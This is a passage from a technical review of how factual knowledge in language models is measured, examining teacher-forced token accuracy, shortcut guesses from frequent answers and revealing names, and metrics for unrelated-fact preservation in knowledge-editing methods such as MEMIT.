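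The simplest way to fix the scoring is to reduce the task to naming the first node, as *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) does. This removes every token that could be predicted from earlier tokens in the answer. It is easy to do with a graph because the hard token is known in advance. For answers like "University of Cambridge", someone would have to identify the hard token in each one.

### Exposure bias

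Exposure bias is another common explanation for why models do worse in free generation than under teacher forcing. It is the claim that a model trained only on correct text performs badly when it has to continue from its own mistakes, so its output gets worse as it goes on. If this is right, free generation understates what the model could do with a clean start. The give-away effect can occur without this weakness, since the imagined model that answered "Harvard University" made one mistake and continued from it well.

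The path-finding task separates the two explanations. Bachmann and Nagarajan gave their small transformer the correct first node and let it generate the rest of the path from its own output. Its accuracy hardly fell, even on paths of length 40. The failure was therefore almost entirely in the first step, and drift contributed little.

Errors can also add up without drift, because longer text has more places to go wrong. With a 1% risk of error at each token, the chance of at least one error is 87% in 200 tokens but 4% in a four-token answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that this kind of calculation is tight only when errors are independent.

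Direct measurements found less exposure bias than many researchers expected. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trained language models on Wikipedia text and had them continue either real passages or passages the models had written. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been much better. On automatic measures of quality and diversity, they were better by only around 1% or less. Human raters also saw a difference of about 1% in quality, and about 3% in how well the continuation fitted its context. Neither gap clearly grew as the passage lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens, which does not fit well with the idea that errors accumulate.

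Tianxing He and colleagues also shuffled the words of the real passages, which lowered one quality score by roughly 6 to 10%. The models recovered as they generated more text.

This evidence has limits for questions about facts. The automatic measures mostly compare wording, and the raters judged whether the text was grammatical, informative and logical, so fluent but false text could score well. He and colleagues note that a model that ignores all context would pass their test. Their models were also small by current standards.

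In a newer experiment, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) did find drift over longer stretches of text. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. In every turn of a conversation, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

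Sinha and colleagues compare their effect to exposure bias, but their effect occurs between turns of a conversation and builds up over many turns, whereas a factual answer usually ends within a few tokens. Drift could also affect only the tokens after the first mistake, and a strict test marks the answer wrong at that mistake.

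## Frequent answers and revealing names: right guesses without the fact

A model can get even the first token of an answer right without knowing the fact, and the strict score does not correct for this. Suppose a model knows 10% of the facts in a dataset and guesses the first token correctly for 30% of the others, so it gets 37% of first tokens right. If it also gets 95% of later tokens right, as in the earlier example, its token accuracy on four-token answers averages 0.81. Its strict score is about 0.32, three times the share of facts it knows.

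Such guesses have at least four sources, which the table orders by how much of the question they use.

| Source of the guess | What it uses | Example | Test that exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common tokens | Nothing | "The" as the first word of an answer | Remove the question |
| Common answers for the relation | The relation | "London" after "was born in" | Swap, mask or invent the subject |
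| Words that often occur near the subject | The subject | "France" for almost anything about Paris | Change the relation |
| Form of the subject's name | The relation and the spelling of the name | "Sweden" as Astrid Lindgren's birthplace | Filter out revealing names |

Only the model's preference for common tokens is strictly a query-independent bias, since it holds whatever the question is. Relations, neighbouring words and names are shortcut cues in the question. A test with an empty question removes these cues, so it would wrongly count a guess from a name as knowledge.

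### Tokens that are likely after any question

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) ran the empty-question test on GPT-2 and GPT-3. The models chose between given answers, and one condition replaced the question with a short lead-in such as "the answer is:" or "because".

On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 62.2% without the question and 58.5% with it. Without the question, it was probably giving the same answer every time, because the next larger model scored 37.8%, which is the score from always giving the opposite answer. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the right ending for a passage from four options, the largest GPT-3 got 43.5% from the endings alone. On CommonsenseQA, however, removing the question left every model below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. How much this bias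 helps therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

When the model can choose from its whole vocabulary, common tokens seldom distinguish the right answer from wrong ones. But they can raise token accuracy on answers like "The Beatles", where a model that would have named a different band can still get "The" right.

### Answers that are common for the relation

Much of the evidence on shortcut cues comes from LAMA, a benchmark that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* LAMA turns facts into sentences with a gap, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ___", and checks whether the model ranks the right word first. Each answer is a single token, so no later tokens can inflate the score. Early studies mostly tested BERT, a model that learns to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one.

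Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, suspected that BERT did well on LAMA partly because some answers are much more frequent than others. They built a second dataset with the answers spread evenly. BERT-large got 30.4% right on LAMA and 16.5% on the new set. The new facts may have been harder, which could explain part of the drop. But Cao and colleagues also masked the subject and found that BERT's answers were distributed much as they had been with real subjects, so BERT was relying largely on the relation.

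*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions* estimates the size of this effect. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues counted how often each answer occurred with phrases such as "[X] debuted on [Y]" in BERT's training text. They compared the most frequent answer for a phrase with the next most frequent one, keeping the subject the same. Being the most frequent raised the chance that BERT-base would predict an answer by 12.4 percentage points. The effect was about 50 points for musical genres and for membership of organisations, averaged over 25 retrained versions of BERT, but almost zero for citizenship. Because they did not retrain the models on altered text, they had to assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the counts and the predictions.

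Some prompts suggest the answer without any subject. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues repeated Meng and colleagues' noise test on 1,209 CounterFact items that GPT-2 XL gets right. For 22 items, adding noise to the subject's name made the answer more probable. Some of these used the pattern "is affiliated with the religion of", which GPT-2 XL always completed with "Islam". For another 37, the answer lost less than 40% of its probability. Two of these prompts ended in "the sport of ice" and "the field of quantum", after which "hockey" and "physics" are easy guesses. The effect is the same as with "Massachusetts", except that the revealing word is in the question.

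Some evidence suggests that newer models don't simply default to the most common kind of answer. *NameBERT* (2026) examines 1,041 questions whose answers are people's names, taken from the factual benchmark SimpleQA. GPT-4o got 33.6% of them right. If it had substituted English names when it didn't know the answer, its wrong answers would have been disproportionately English, but their mix of origins largely matched that of the correct answers. This is evidence against a general default to English names, but the model could still be using shortcut cues, since guessing a Japanese name for a question about Japan would produce the same pattern.

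### Words that often occur near the subject

A model may also pick a word because it often appears with the subject, whatever the question asks. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested how often co-occurrence alone gives the right answer. They counted how many documents in the Pile, GPT-J's training data, mention both the subject and each candidate answer. For each LAMA question, they chose the candidate with the highest count from the answers that occur for that relation. This rule got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did when choosing from the same candidates.

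The match doesn't prove that GPT-J works this way, because a model that had learned the facts would also do better on pairs with high counts. Documents that mention Canada and Ottawa together often state that Ottawa is the capital. The errors are more informative. In 38% of GPT-J's failures, it preferred a word that occurs with the subject more often than the right answer does. For example, it gave Tokyo instead of Kyoto as the place where Yutaka Abe died (43 shared documents against 14), and Google instead of Nokia as the owner of Bell Labs (5,167 against 1,744). The share rose to 95% when the right answer hardly ever occurs with the subject, but some of that rise is automatic, because almost any wrong answer would then have a higher count.

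A cleaner test keeps the subject and changes the relation. Elazar and colleagues wrote 194 sentence patterns that call for the same type of answer but usually a different one, such as "[X] was sold to [Y]" in place of "[X] is a product of [Y]". A model that keeps giving the answer that appears most often with the subject is ignoring the relation. One example in their data is "Paris is not the capital of", completed with "France". Appearing most often with the subject raised an answer's chance by 18.5 points in BERT-base, but by only 5.8 points in RoBERTa, a similar model that they retrained on the same text. The effect varied even more between relations. Across the 25 retrained BERTs, it averaged about 58 points for capitals and manufacturers, and 2 points for places of birth.

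Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, found related shortcuts in ten newer open models, including 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and OLMo2. They asked the models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and separately asked for the length of each river. They balanced the questions so that each cue, such as a river's popularity, pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues. Models were 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also the more popular one, and 1.05 to 1.15 times as likely when its name was closer in meaning to words like "longest" than to words like "shortest". These effects persisted at every model size, although larger models relied more on the numbers they had given separately, and all the models did so more when they wrote out their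 reasoning first. Comparing two rivers is a different task from recalling one fact, so the figures don't carry over directly to teacher-forced scores.

### What the subject's name gives away

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, introduced the problem with an imagined quiz. A contestant correctly says that the native language of the actor Jean Marais is French. Asked about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the contestant says Italian. The score is 50%, but the second answer casts doubt on whether the contestant knew the first. BERT-base gave the same two answers. It also gave Albanian for Orane Demazis and English for Annick Alane, who both spoke French.

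To measure the effect, they removed questions with revealing names from LAMA in two steps:

1. They deleted every question whose answer appears inside the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.
2. They asked BERT to complete "Jean is a common name in the following language:", and did the same for "Marais". If the right answer was among the top three for either name, they deleted the question. They used similar prompts with "city" and "country" for questions about birthplaces, nationality and places of death.

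BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and to 20.2% after the second. Names that contain the answer therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the drop, and the subtler cue of names that sound French or Italian accounted for only about two points. The second filter covers only some of the relations, so its effect on questions about people was probably larger than its effect on the overall average.

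A drop like this could also occur if the remaining questions were harder. Poerner and colleagues tested a version of BERT that received a vector representing the person or thing instead of the name, so it could not read the spelling. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. The remaining questions were therefore not much harder for a model without access to the names.

Current language models have the associations needed for such guesses. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), the best language-model method scored 0.776 at identifying a person's nationality from the name alone, among 99 nationalities. That doesn't show that models use the name when they have better information. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) asks for facts about subjects identified by indirect clues in the surrounding text instead of by name.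 It finds that the clues mattered more than the real names used in that text, which caused no consistent bias. But the test used a limited set of common names, and an ordinary ZsRE or CounterFact question has no surrounding text that could outweigh the name.

### PRISM: sorting right answers by how the model reached them

Filtering LAMA shows how much a score depends on revealing names, but it doesn't identify what a model has actually memorised. For that purpose, Saynova and colleagues developed PRISM, a procedure that builds a separate set of examples for each model. It uses three criteria:

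- **Fact completion.** The prompt states a subject and relation, and the prediction is the right type of answer, such as a city for a birthplace. Predictions like "the" don't qualify.
- **Confidence.** The same prediction is among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt.
- **No heuristics.** The prediction does not overlap with the subject's name, and neither the name nor the prompt suggests it. The subject must also be well known enough for the model to have probably memorised the fact, which they judged by whether its Wikipedia page views for 2019 exceeded 1,000.

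The test for prompt bias is to replace the subject with a word like "He" or "It" and check whether the prediction is still among the model's top ten. The test for names is to ask the model in which city or country the name is common, and check whether the prediction is among the top ten answers.

These criteria sort predictions into the four scenarios described earlier: ordinary text continuation, guesswork, heuristics recall and exact recall. A prediction counts as exact recall only if it meets all three criteria and is correct. The examples of heuristics recall use invented subjects, about whom there is nothing to memorise. GPT-2 XL confidently predicted that "Serok Nuvrome" was a citizen of Ukraine, apparently because of the name, and that "Balo Windhair" was a citizen of Canada, its usual answer to that kind of prompt. Among LAMA's facts for seven relations, only 191 different facts qualified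 as exact recall for GPT-2 XL and 601 for Llama 2 13B.

Saynova and colleagues also applied the heuristics tests to the 1,209 CounterFact items that GPT-2 XL gets right. They flagged 510 as possible heuristics: 335 because of the prompt, 155 because of a person's name and 20 because of both. They also found 365 items that the model is unlikely to have memorised, judging by their low page views. The two groups share 172 items, so together they cover 703, or 58% of the right answers. About 478 items (40%) pass both checks, and the remaining 28 seem to have no popularity figure.

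The 478 may still include lucky guesses, because the confidence test needs several prompts per fact and CounterFact has only one. The filters also miss some cues. PRISM gives the Japanese origin of Shibuya-kei, a style of pop music, as an example of exact recall, even though the name alone suggests it. Saynova and colleagues say they had no filter for names of things other than people.

Conversely, a flag shows only that a cue was available. The name filter flagged 175 of the 205 items it could check, and GPT-2 XL may well have known many of those facts. Popularity is also only a rough guide to memorisation. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that a curve based on model size and how often a topic appears in the training data explains about 60% of the variation in how well 16 models recall scholarly references. This supports using popularity to estimate averages, but leaves much room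 for error on any single fact. The 510 and 365 are best read as counts of right answers that don't establish knowledge, since the model may still have known some of those facts.

Measurements of the model's internal states give some support for the distinction. Saynova and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Meng and colleagues restored single internal states after blurring the subject. Restoring a middle-layer state at the end of the subject's name had a clear effect for exact recall, but not for the other scenarios. A small classifier trained on such measurements could tell the four scenarios apart with 72 to 78% accuracy, where chance is 25%. The separation may be less clean for real subjects about whom a model has learned something, but not the fact in question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) hypothesizes that wrong answers built on learned associations with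 the subject follow much the same internal process as factual recall.

### When a known fact scores low

Frequency can also push a score down. Holtzman and colleagues use the term surface form competition for what happens when several strings express the same answer and have to share its probability. Asked what someone should use to submerge himself in water, a model may give most of the probability to "Bathtub", leaving little for the listed option "Whirlpool bath". Similarly, GPT-3 correctly preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it preferred "Canada" when the right option read "U.S. of A.". It had the right country but found the wording unlikely. (They propose a correction that divides an answer's probability by its probability without the question.)

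Their experiments used multiple-choice questions, but teacher-forced token accuracy has the same weakness. Suppose a model knows that Humphrey works at MIT, and gives "MIT" a probability of 0.55 and "Massachusetts" 0.35. If the reference answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", the model misses the first token but gets the other three right, and scores 0.75. The model that ranked Harvard first also scored 0.75. If the reference is "MIT" and the model ranks "Massachusetts" first, it scores 0 despite knowing the answer, assuming that "MIT" is one token.

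The strict score is 0 in both cases, so it underrates a model that knows a fact but words it differently. It also overrates a model that guesses well. These errors can partly cancel in an average, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

### Is a good guess a kind of knowledge?

A model that infers Sweden from "Astrid Lindgren" arguably does know something. The link between names and countries is real, the model had to learn it in training, and a person who used it well would seem well informed. But Elazar and colleagues' allowance for people missing from the training data doesn't cover the models they tested, because those models were trained on Wikipedia and the test facts come from a knowledge base built on it.

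A good guess shows general knowledge about names, but not that the model knows the particular fact. Suppose 80% of the people with Swedish-sounding names in a dataset were born in Sweden. A model that always answers "Sweden" for them scores 80%, and so does a model that has memorised a random 80% of their birthplaces and gets the rest wrong, so average accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. On the people born elsewhere, the first model scores 0% and the second still scores about 80%.

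Even a model that associates an answer with the right subject and relation may not have learned the fact. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, trained Llama 3 and Gemma on plain statements of invented facts, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The models answered every direct question correctly, but they gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as without the "not". Llama 3 8B correctly answered only 38.8% of questions that combined two of the facts, compared with 92.5% when the training text conveyed the same facts indirectly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the plain statements mostly taught the models which words go together.

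Whether a guess should count depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to predict how often a model will be right on similar questions can include guesses. But knowledge-editing researchers want to know what happened to a particular fact, and guesses can hide damage to it. If an edit to another fact erases what the model knew about Lindgren's birthplace, the model can still guess Sweden from her name, so the score for knowledge preservation doesn't change.

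## Whether the score follows what the model knows

A measure of knowledge should be clearly higher on facts a model knows than on facts it doesn't, and it should fall when an edit damages the model's knowledge. Liu and colleagues found that teacher-forced token accuracy did badly on both tests. Other researchers have scored the same unedited models with and without teacher forcing, or used teacher forcing to search for memorised text. Their results mostly support the same conclusion, though each experiment has other possible explanations.

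### Facts the model knows and facts it doesn't

Liu and colleagues had an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer, in its own words, 2,000 of the ZsRE questions used to test knowledge preservation. They used GPT-5-nano to judge whether each answer agreed with the reference answer, then measured token accuracy separately for the questions where it did and those where it didn't. They did the same with CounterFact, using the comparison between a true and a false answer in place of token accuracy.

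| Dataset | Measure | Model's own answer agreed with the reference | Model's own answer disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZsRE | Share of questions | 33% | 67% |
| ZsRE | Token accuracy | 40.6% | 37.6% |
| ZsRE | Exact match | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| CounterFact | Share of questions | 51% | 49% |
| CounterFact | True answer preferred to false one | 97.6% | 81.2% |
| CounterFact | Exact match | 35.7% | 0.0% |

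On ZsRE, token accuracy was only three points higher for the facts that the model could state than for those it could not. If the two groups are typical, a similar model would score about 38% knowing none of the facts and about 41% knowing all of them. Liu and colleagues give no margin of error, so even the three-point difference is uncertain. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of around 0.35 (a guess), the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, and the true difference could be close to zero or about six points.

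The score is too high on facts the model apparently doesn't know, where it gets more than a third of the tokens right, and too low on facts it does know, where it misses 59% of them. The model misses at least one token on 99.5% of the known facts. These misses probably come from the wording. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, the question asks who played Desmond Doss's father, and the reference answer "Hugo Weaving" comes right after it. A chat model might instead begin with "The" or "Desmond", and then it misses "Hugo" even if it was about to name the right actor.

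The two groups may score almost the same because the missed token is usually the first. Suppose the model always misses the first token of a four-token answer because of its style, and gets each later token right half the time. It scores 0.375 on average whether or not it knows the fact, because it misses the only token that depends on knowing it. Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy by position, so this is only a possible explanation.

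The three-point gap seems to depend partly on pairing a chat model with a question. CounterFact mostly uses unfinished sentences, such as "Carlo Rovelli was employed in", where the answer is a natural next word. On these prompts, the model matched the reference exactly for 35.7% of the known facts. Token accuracy might separate known from unknown facts better in this format, but Liu and colleagues didn't report token accuracy for CounterFact.

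Comparing two answers separated the groups by 16 points, but the model still gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one for 81.2% of the facts it had failed to state, where chance would give 50%. Some of this may be partial knowledge. A model that wrongly places Rovelli in Chicago may still rank Pittsburgh above Paris, which counts as knowledge under the looser definition based on ranking. The dataset also pairs each true answer with a false one that tends to start out less probable, so the choice of pairs explains part of the result.

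Liu and colleagues attribute the 37.6% on unknown facts to query-independent biases. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they never scored the same answers without the question or with a different subject. Without such a control, the 37.6% mixes tokens predictable from earlier answer tokens, tokens common after any question, and guesses based on the relation or the subject's name. The guesses depend on the question, so they are not query-independent biases.

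A model may also know some of the facts it is marked wrong on, because the judge can make mistakes and a model that fails once may succeed when asked differently. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, collected questions that a model had answered wrongly and then asked about the same facts in other forms, including rephrased questions. The unedited models got some of these right. Multiple-choice and yes/no questions allow lucky guesses, but the result still shows that a single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model doesn't know a fact.

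### Unedited models scored in two ways

Pohl and colleagues scored unedited models on 2,048 records from each of four editing datasets, and compared token accuracy with their string-matching test of 20 generated tokens. One of the datasets, MQuAKE, tests whether a model draws the right conclusions from an edited fact. Another, RippleEdits, also tests whether facts that the edit should not affect stay the same.

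| Dataset | GPT-J, token accuracy | GPT-J, generated text | GPT-2 XL, token accuracy | GPT-2 XL, generated text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZsRE | 0.278 | 0.066 | 0.239 | 0.049 |
| MQuAKE | 0.204 | 0.050 | 0.189 | 0.060 |
| CounterFact | 0.095 | 0.200 | 0.072 | 0.135 |
| RippleEdits | 0.353 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.562 |

On ZsRE and MQuAKE, token accuracy was three to five times as high as the score for generated text. The 20-token limit doesn't explain the gap on ZsRE, because longer outputs hardly raised the scores there. String matching also makes errors, but Pohl and colleagues found few cases where it rejected a correct answer.

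The order reverses on the other two datasets. CounterFact answers tend to be short, which leaves few easy later tokens. A string match can also succeed anywhere in the 20 tokens, while token accuracy requires the answer to come first. RippleEdits accepts several names for the same answer in generated text, and it deliberately includes questions that the unedited model answers correctly. The gap changes direction between datasets, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct token accuracy.

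The obvious alternative explanation for the high ZsRE scores is that the models already knew many of the answers. In some versions of the dataset, the edits insert true facts. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses one of these versions and also scores edits by teacher-forced token accuracy.

Prior knowledge can explain only part of GPT-J's score, however. Suppose GPT-J knows the 6.6% of ZsRE answers that it writes and gets every token of those right. Its average on the remaining questions must then be

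$$\frac{0.278 - 0.066}{1 - 0.066} \approx 0.23$$

If GPT-J gets fewer tokens right on the known facts, its average on the others is even higher. Knowledge could explain the whole 0.278 only if GPT-J knew at least four times as many answers as it can produce.

MQuAKE is a better test of the rival explanation because its edits are false. In the record that Pohl and colleagues print, the edits make the football coach Fernando Santos a British citizen and Zimbabwe's president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, the British head of state. The correct answer to a question about the head of state of Santos's country then becomes "Emmerson Mnangagwa". An unedited model cannot know this, since it isn't true. But once the test has supplied "Emmerson", a model trained on text about Zimbabwe can complete the name. If most records are similar, hardly any of GPT-J's score of 0.204 on MQuAKE comes from knowing the answers.

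#### Which metric produced the scores in HalluEditBench?

Huang and colleagues used the rival explanation to argue for a new benchmark. They reported that an unedited Llama 2 7B had an accuracy of 37.49% on ZsRE, 47.40% on a set of recent facts from Wikidata, and 61.35% on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies. They concluded that the model already answered many of the questions correctly, and that high scores after editing would therefore be weak evidence that editing can correct mistakes.

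This conclusion holds only if accuracy means the share of questions answered correctly, which is doubtful. Huang and colleagues followed the evaluation setting of *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024). That paper describes greedy decoding and defines edit success on whole answers, which would make the figures free-generation scores. But its experiments used EasyEdit, shared software that for years tested edits with teacher forcing. The two papers' scores almost certainly come from the same calculation, because they nearly match after editing: 96.86% and 96.77% on ZsRE for ROME, and 53.82% and 53.93% for FT-L, which fine-tunes a single layer.

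A later result makes teacher forcing the more likely explanation for Huang and colleagues' score. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Guoxiu He, Song and colleagues (2025) had unedited models generate up to 50 tokens and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They took ZsRE from KnowEdit, as did *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. Llama-2-7B-Chat got 2.54% right, compared with Huang and colleagues' 37.49% for Llama 2 7B. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 2.70% and Mistral-7B-Instruct 3.77%.

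Guoxiu He and colleagues also describe this version of ZsRE as counterfactual. Their examples of failed edits include "Hornax" as the constellation containing the star Tau Herculis, which is in Hercules. If most of the answers to be inserted are false, no unedited model should give 37% of them in full, but it could easily get 37% of their tokens right when the test supplies the preceding ones. Huang and colleagues' figures are therefore probably token accuracies, although neither their paper nor the one it follows says so.

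HalluEditBench, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, avoids the problem of prior knowledge by using only questions that a model answers wrongly before editing. They retrieved 143,557 facts from Wikidata, removed those with more than one correct answer, and questioned three models on the rest. For each model, they sampled about 2,000 of the questions it answered wrongly, of which Llama 2 7B had 12,619. Each model's score before editing is therefore 0%.

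The filter works because HalluEditBench compares the answers that the models produce. With token accuracy, the models would probably start well above zero on the same questions. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 got 67% of ZsRE questions wrong. Those questions form a set filtered in much the same way, and Llama 3's token accuracy on them was 37.6%.

### Damage to unrelated facts

Researchers also use teacher-forced token accuracy to measure how well an edited model preserves its knowledge. Liu and colleagues tested this use by varying how much damage the editing could do.

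They used MEMIT, which chooses a change $\Delta$ to a matrix of weights $W$ by minimising

$$\sum_i \lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - m_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \lVert \Delta k_j \rVert^2$$

Here $k_i$ is the internal representation that enters the matrix when the model reads a fact to be edited, and $m_i$ is the output that would make the model give the new answer. The first sum is small when the edits succeed. In the second sum, $k_j$ is the representation of unrelated text, so $\Delta k_j$ is the unwanted shift in the output. The weight $\lambda$, usually 15,000, sets how heavily the method penalises that shift. Liu and colleagues varied it from 1.5 million down to 150 when inserting 2,000 ZsRE facts in one batch.

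They compared token accuracy with two measures that need no reference answer. Both compare the model's prediction for the first token after the question before and after editing. The first is the KL divergence mentioned earlier. If the unedited model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the edited model gives it $p^*(v)$, then

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) = \sum_{v \in V} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p^*(v)}$$

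It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as the edited model lowers the probability of tokens that had high probability under the original model.

The second measure, top-$k$ overlap, is easier to interpret. Let $S_k$ be the set of the $k$ most probable tokens before the edit and $S_k^*$ the set afterwards. The overlap is

$$\frac{|S_k \cap S_k^*|}{k}$$

With $k = 1$ and many questions, this is the share of questions where the most probable first token stays the same.

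The same change can look small by KL divergence and large by top-$k$ overlap. Suppose the original model gives "Hugo" a probability of 0.5 and "The" 0.3, and an edit only swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence is about 0.10 and the top-2 overlap is 1, but the top-1 overlap falls to 0. Computing the overlap at several values of $k$ shows whether a token has just changed places with a close competitor.

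As Liu and colleagues weakened the constraint, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave these results on unrelated ZsRE questions:

| Constraint strength $\lambda$ | Token accuracy | Every token right | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap | Top-5 overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 38.5% | 0.2% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 39.4% | 0.6% | 0.046 | 82.6% | 90.4% |
| 150,000 | 42.2% | 3.6% | 0.448 | 56.0% | 72.7% |
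| 15,000 | 43.4% | 5.2% | 0.659 | 43.6% | 65.4% |
| 1,500 | 43.1% | 4.6% | 0.761 | 38.4% | 60.1% |
| 150 | 42.9% | 4.8% | 1.032 | 29.4% | 52.7% |

Top-1 overlap fell from 82.6% to 29.4% as the constraint weakened, while token accuracy stayed at or above its pre-editing value. Someone who looked only at token accuracy would conclude that the edits had slightly improved the model's knowledge of unrelated facts.

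Liu and colleagues summarise how well each measure follows the internal shift with Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation. It is the number of pairs that two measures rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. They report 0.60 for token accuracy but ignore the sign. Token accuracy is higher in the row with more damage in 12 of the table's 15 pairs of rows and lower in the other 3, which gives $(12-3)/15 = 0.60$. A measure of preservation should fall as damage rises, so token accuracy's correlation with preservation is −0.60.

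The edits cannot have taught the model unrelated facts, so the rise must have another cause, plausibly the form of the answers. Editing 2,000 facts makes the model more likely to give a short answer straight after a ZsRE question. If it also does this for unrelated questions, it will more often begin with the token that the test expects. The share of answers with every token right rose from 0.2% to about 5%, which supports this explanation.

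But the same explanation weakens the case against the edited models. If the original model began with "The" and the edited one begins with "Hugo", the top-1 overlap for that question drops to 0 even if the edited model can still name the actor. Some of the fall from 82.6% to 29.4% could be a change in style. Liu and colleagues define preservation as unchanged behaviour, so they count a change in style as damage. It is less clear how much knowledge the models lost. Having the edited models answer the unrelated questions in their own words, with the same judge as before, would have helped to settle this.

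Severe damage eventually lowers token accuracy in some models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 38.6% on ZsRE before editing. Its score peaked at 46.5% at $\lambda$ = 150,000, when its top-1 overlap had already fallen to 17.0%, and then dropped to 23.9% at the weakest constraint. In GPT-2 XL, token accuracy stayed between 23.8% and 26.5% while top-1 overlap fell to 56.5%.

On CounterFact, Llama 3's score on the comparison between two answers at least fell, as it should, from 89.7% at the strongest constraint to 87.1% at the weakest, while top-1 overlap fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. The comparison detects damage only when the false answer ranks above the true one, so a model can change a good deal without its score falling much.

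#### Ten editors ranked by each measure

The choice of measure matters most when researchers compare editing methods. Liu and colleagues applied ten editors to Llama 3, eight of them MEMIT and methods that build on it. This table gives the results on unrelated ZsRE questions, ordered by token accuracy:

| Editor | Token accuracy | Top-1 overlap | Top-10 overlap | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
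| AdaEdit | 48.0% | 13.8% | 43.6% | 2.19 |
| PMET | 47.8% | 13.1% | 42.2% | 2.29 |
| AlphaEdit | 45.3% | 32.6% | 63.8% | 0.92 |
| NAMET | 43.7% | 44.1% | 71.2% | 0.61 |
| MEMIT | 43.3% | 46.0% | 71.6% | 0.59 |
| PRUNE | 43.3% | 46.2% | 71.7% | 0.59 |
| RECT | 43.3% | 46.6% | 71.8% | 0.58 |
| EMMET | 42.7% | 42.7% | 68.7% | 0.69 |
| WISE | 39.3% | 53.1% | 57.5% | 1.75 |
| RLEdit | 36.7% | 1.65% | 15.1% | 3.51 |

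AdaEdit and PMET score highest on token accuracy but rank near the bottom on the other measures. Token accuracy and top-1 overlap put 28 of the 42 untied pairs of editors in opposite orders, so for these methods, token accuracy would do worse than chance at predicting which of two editors has the higher top-1 overlap.

After editing with RLEdit, the model kept its original first token on fewer than 2% of the questions, and its score on CounterFact's two-answer comparison dropped to 49.2%, about what random choice would give. But its token accuracy fell only slightly, to 36.7%, within two points of the unedited model's.

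The alternative measures also rank some methods differently from each other. WISE, which stores new facts in additional parameters, ranks first on top-1 overlap but seventh on both KL divergence and top-10 overlap. It apparently leaves the most probable token unchanged more often than the other methods do but changes the rest of the distribution more.

Liu and colleagues also argue that a good measure should rank editors similarly on different datasets. The Kendall correlation between the rankings on ZsRE and CounterFact was 0.97 for top-1 overlap, 0.75 for KL divergence, and only 0.28 for the share of answers with every token right. The −0.09 they list under token accuracy compares rankings by two different measures, token accuracy on ZsRE and the two-answer comparison on CounterFact, so it doesn't show whether token accuracy would rank the editors consistently across datasets.

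#### What the alternative measures leave out

The case for KL divergence and top-$k$ overlap rests largely on how closely they follow the internal shift $\lVert \Delta k_j \rVert$. With Llama 3, both had a rank correlation of 1.00 with it. This shows that they are sensitive to the size of a change in the model, but not that they measure lost knowledge, since an edit can move internal representations a long way without changing an answer, or a short way and still change it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the constraint doesn't uniquely determine how well an edit preserves other behaviour, but they use it because the constraint is meant to limit drift in that behaviour.

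Both measures also use only the first token of the response. This keeps answer tokens out of the input, but a model that answers "University of Cambridge" before an edit and "University of Oxford" afterwards has perfect top-1 overlap, because both answers start with "University". If a chat model begins most answers with "The", the first token may be almost unrelated to the fact. Liu and colleagues list ignoring later tokens as a limitation, but consider it a reasonable trade-off for a simple measure.

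### Passages selected under teacher forcing

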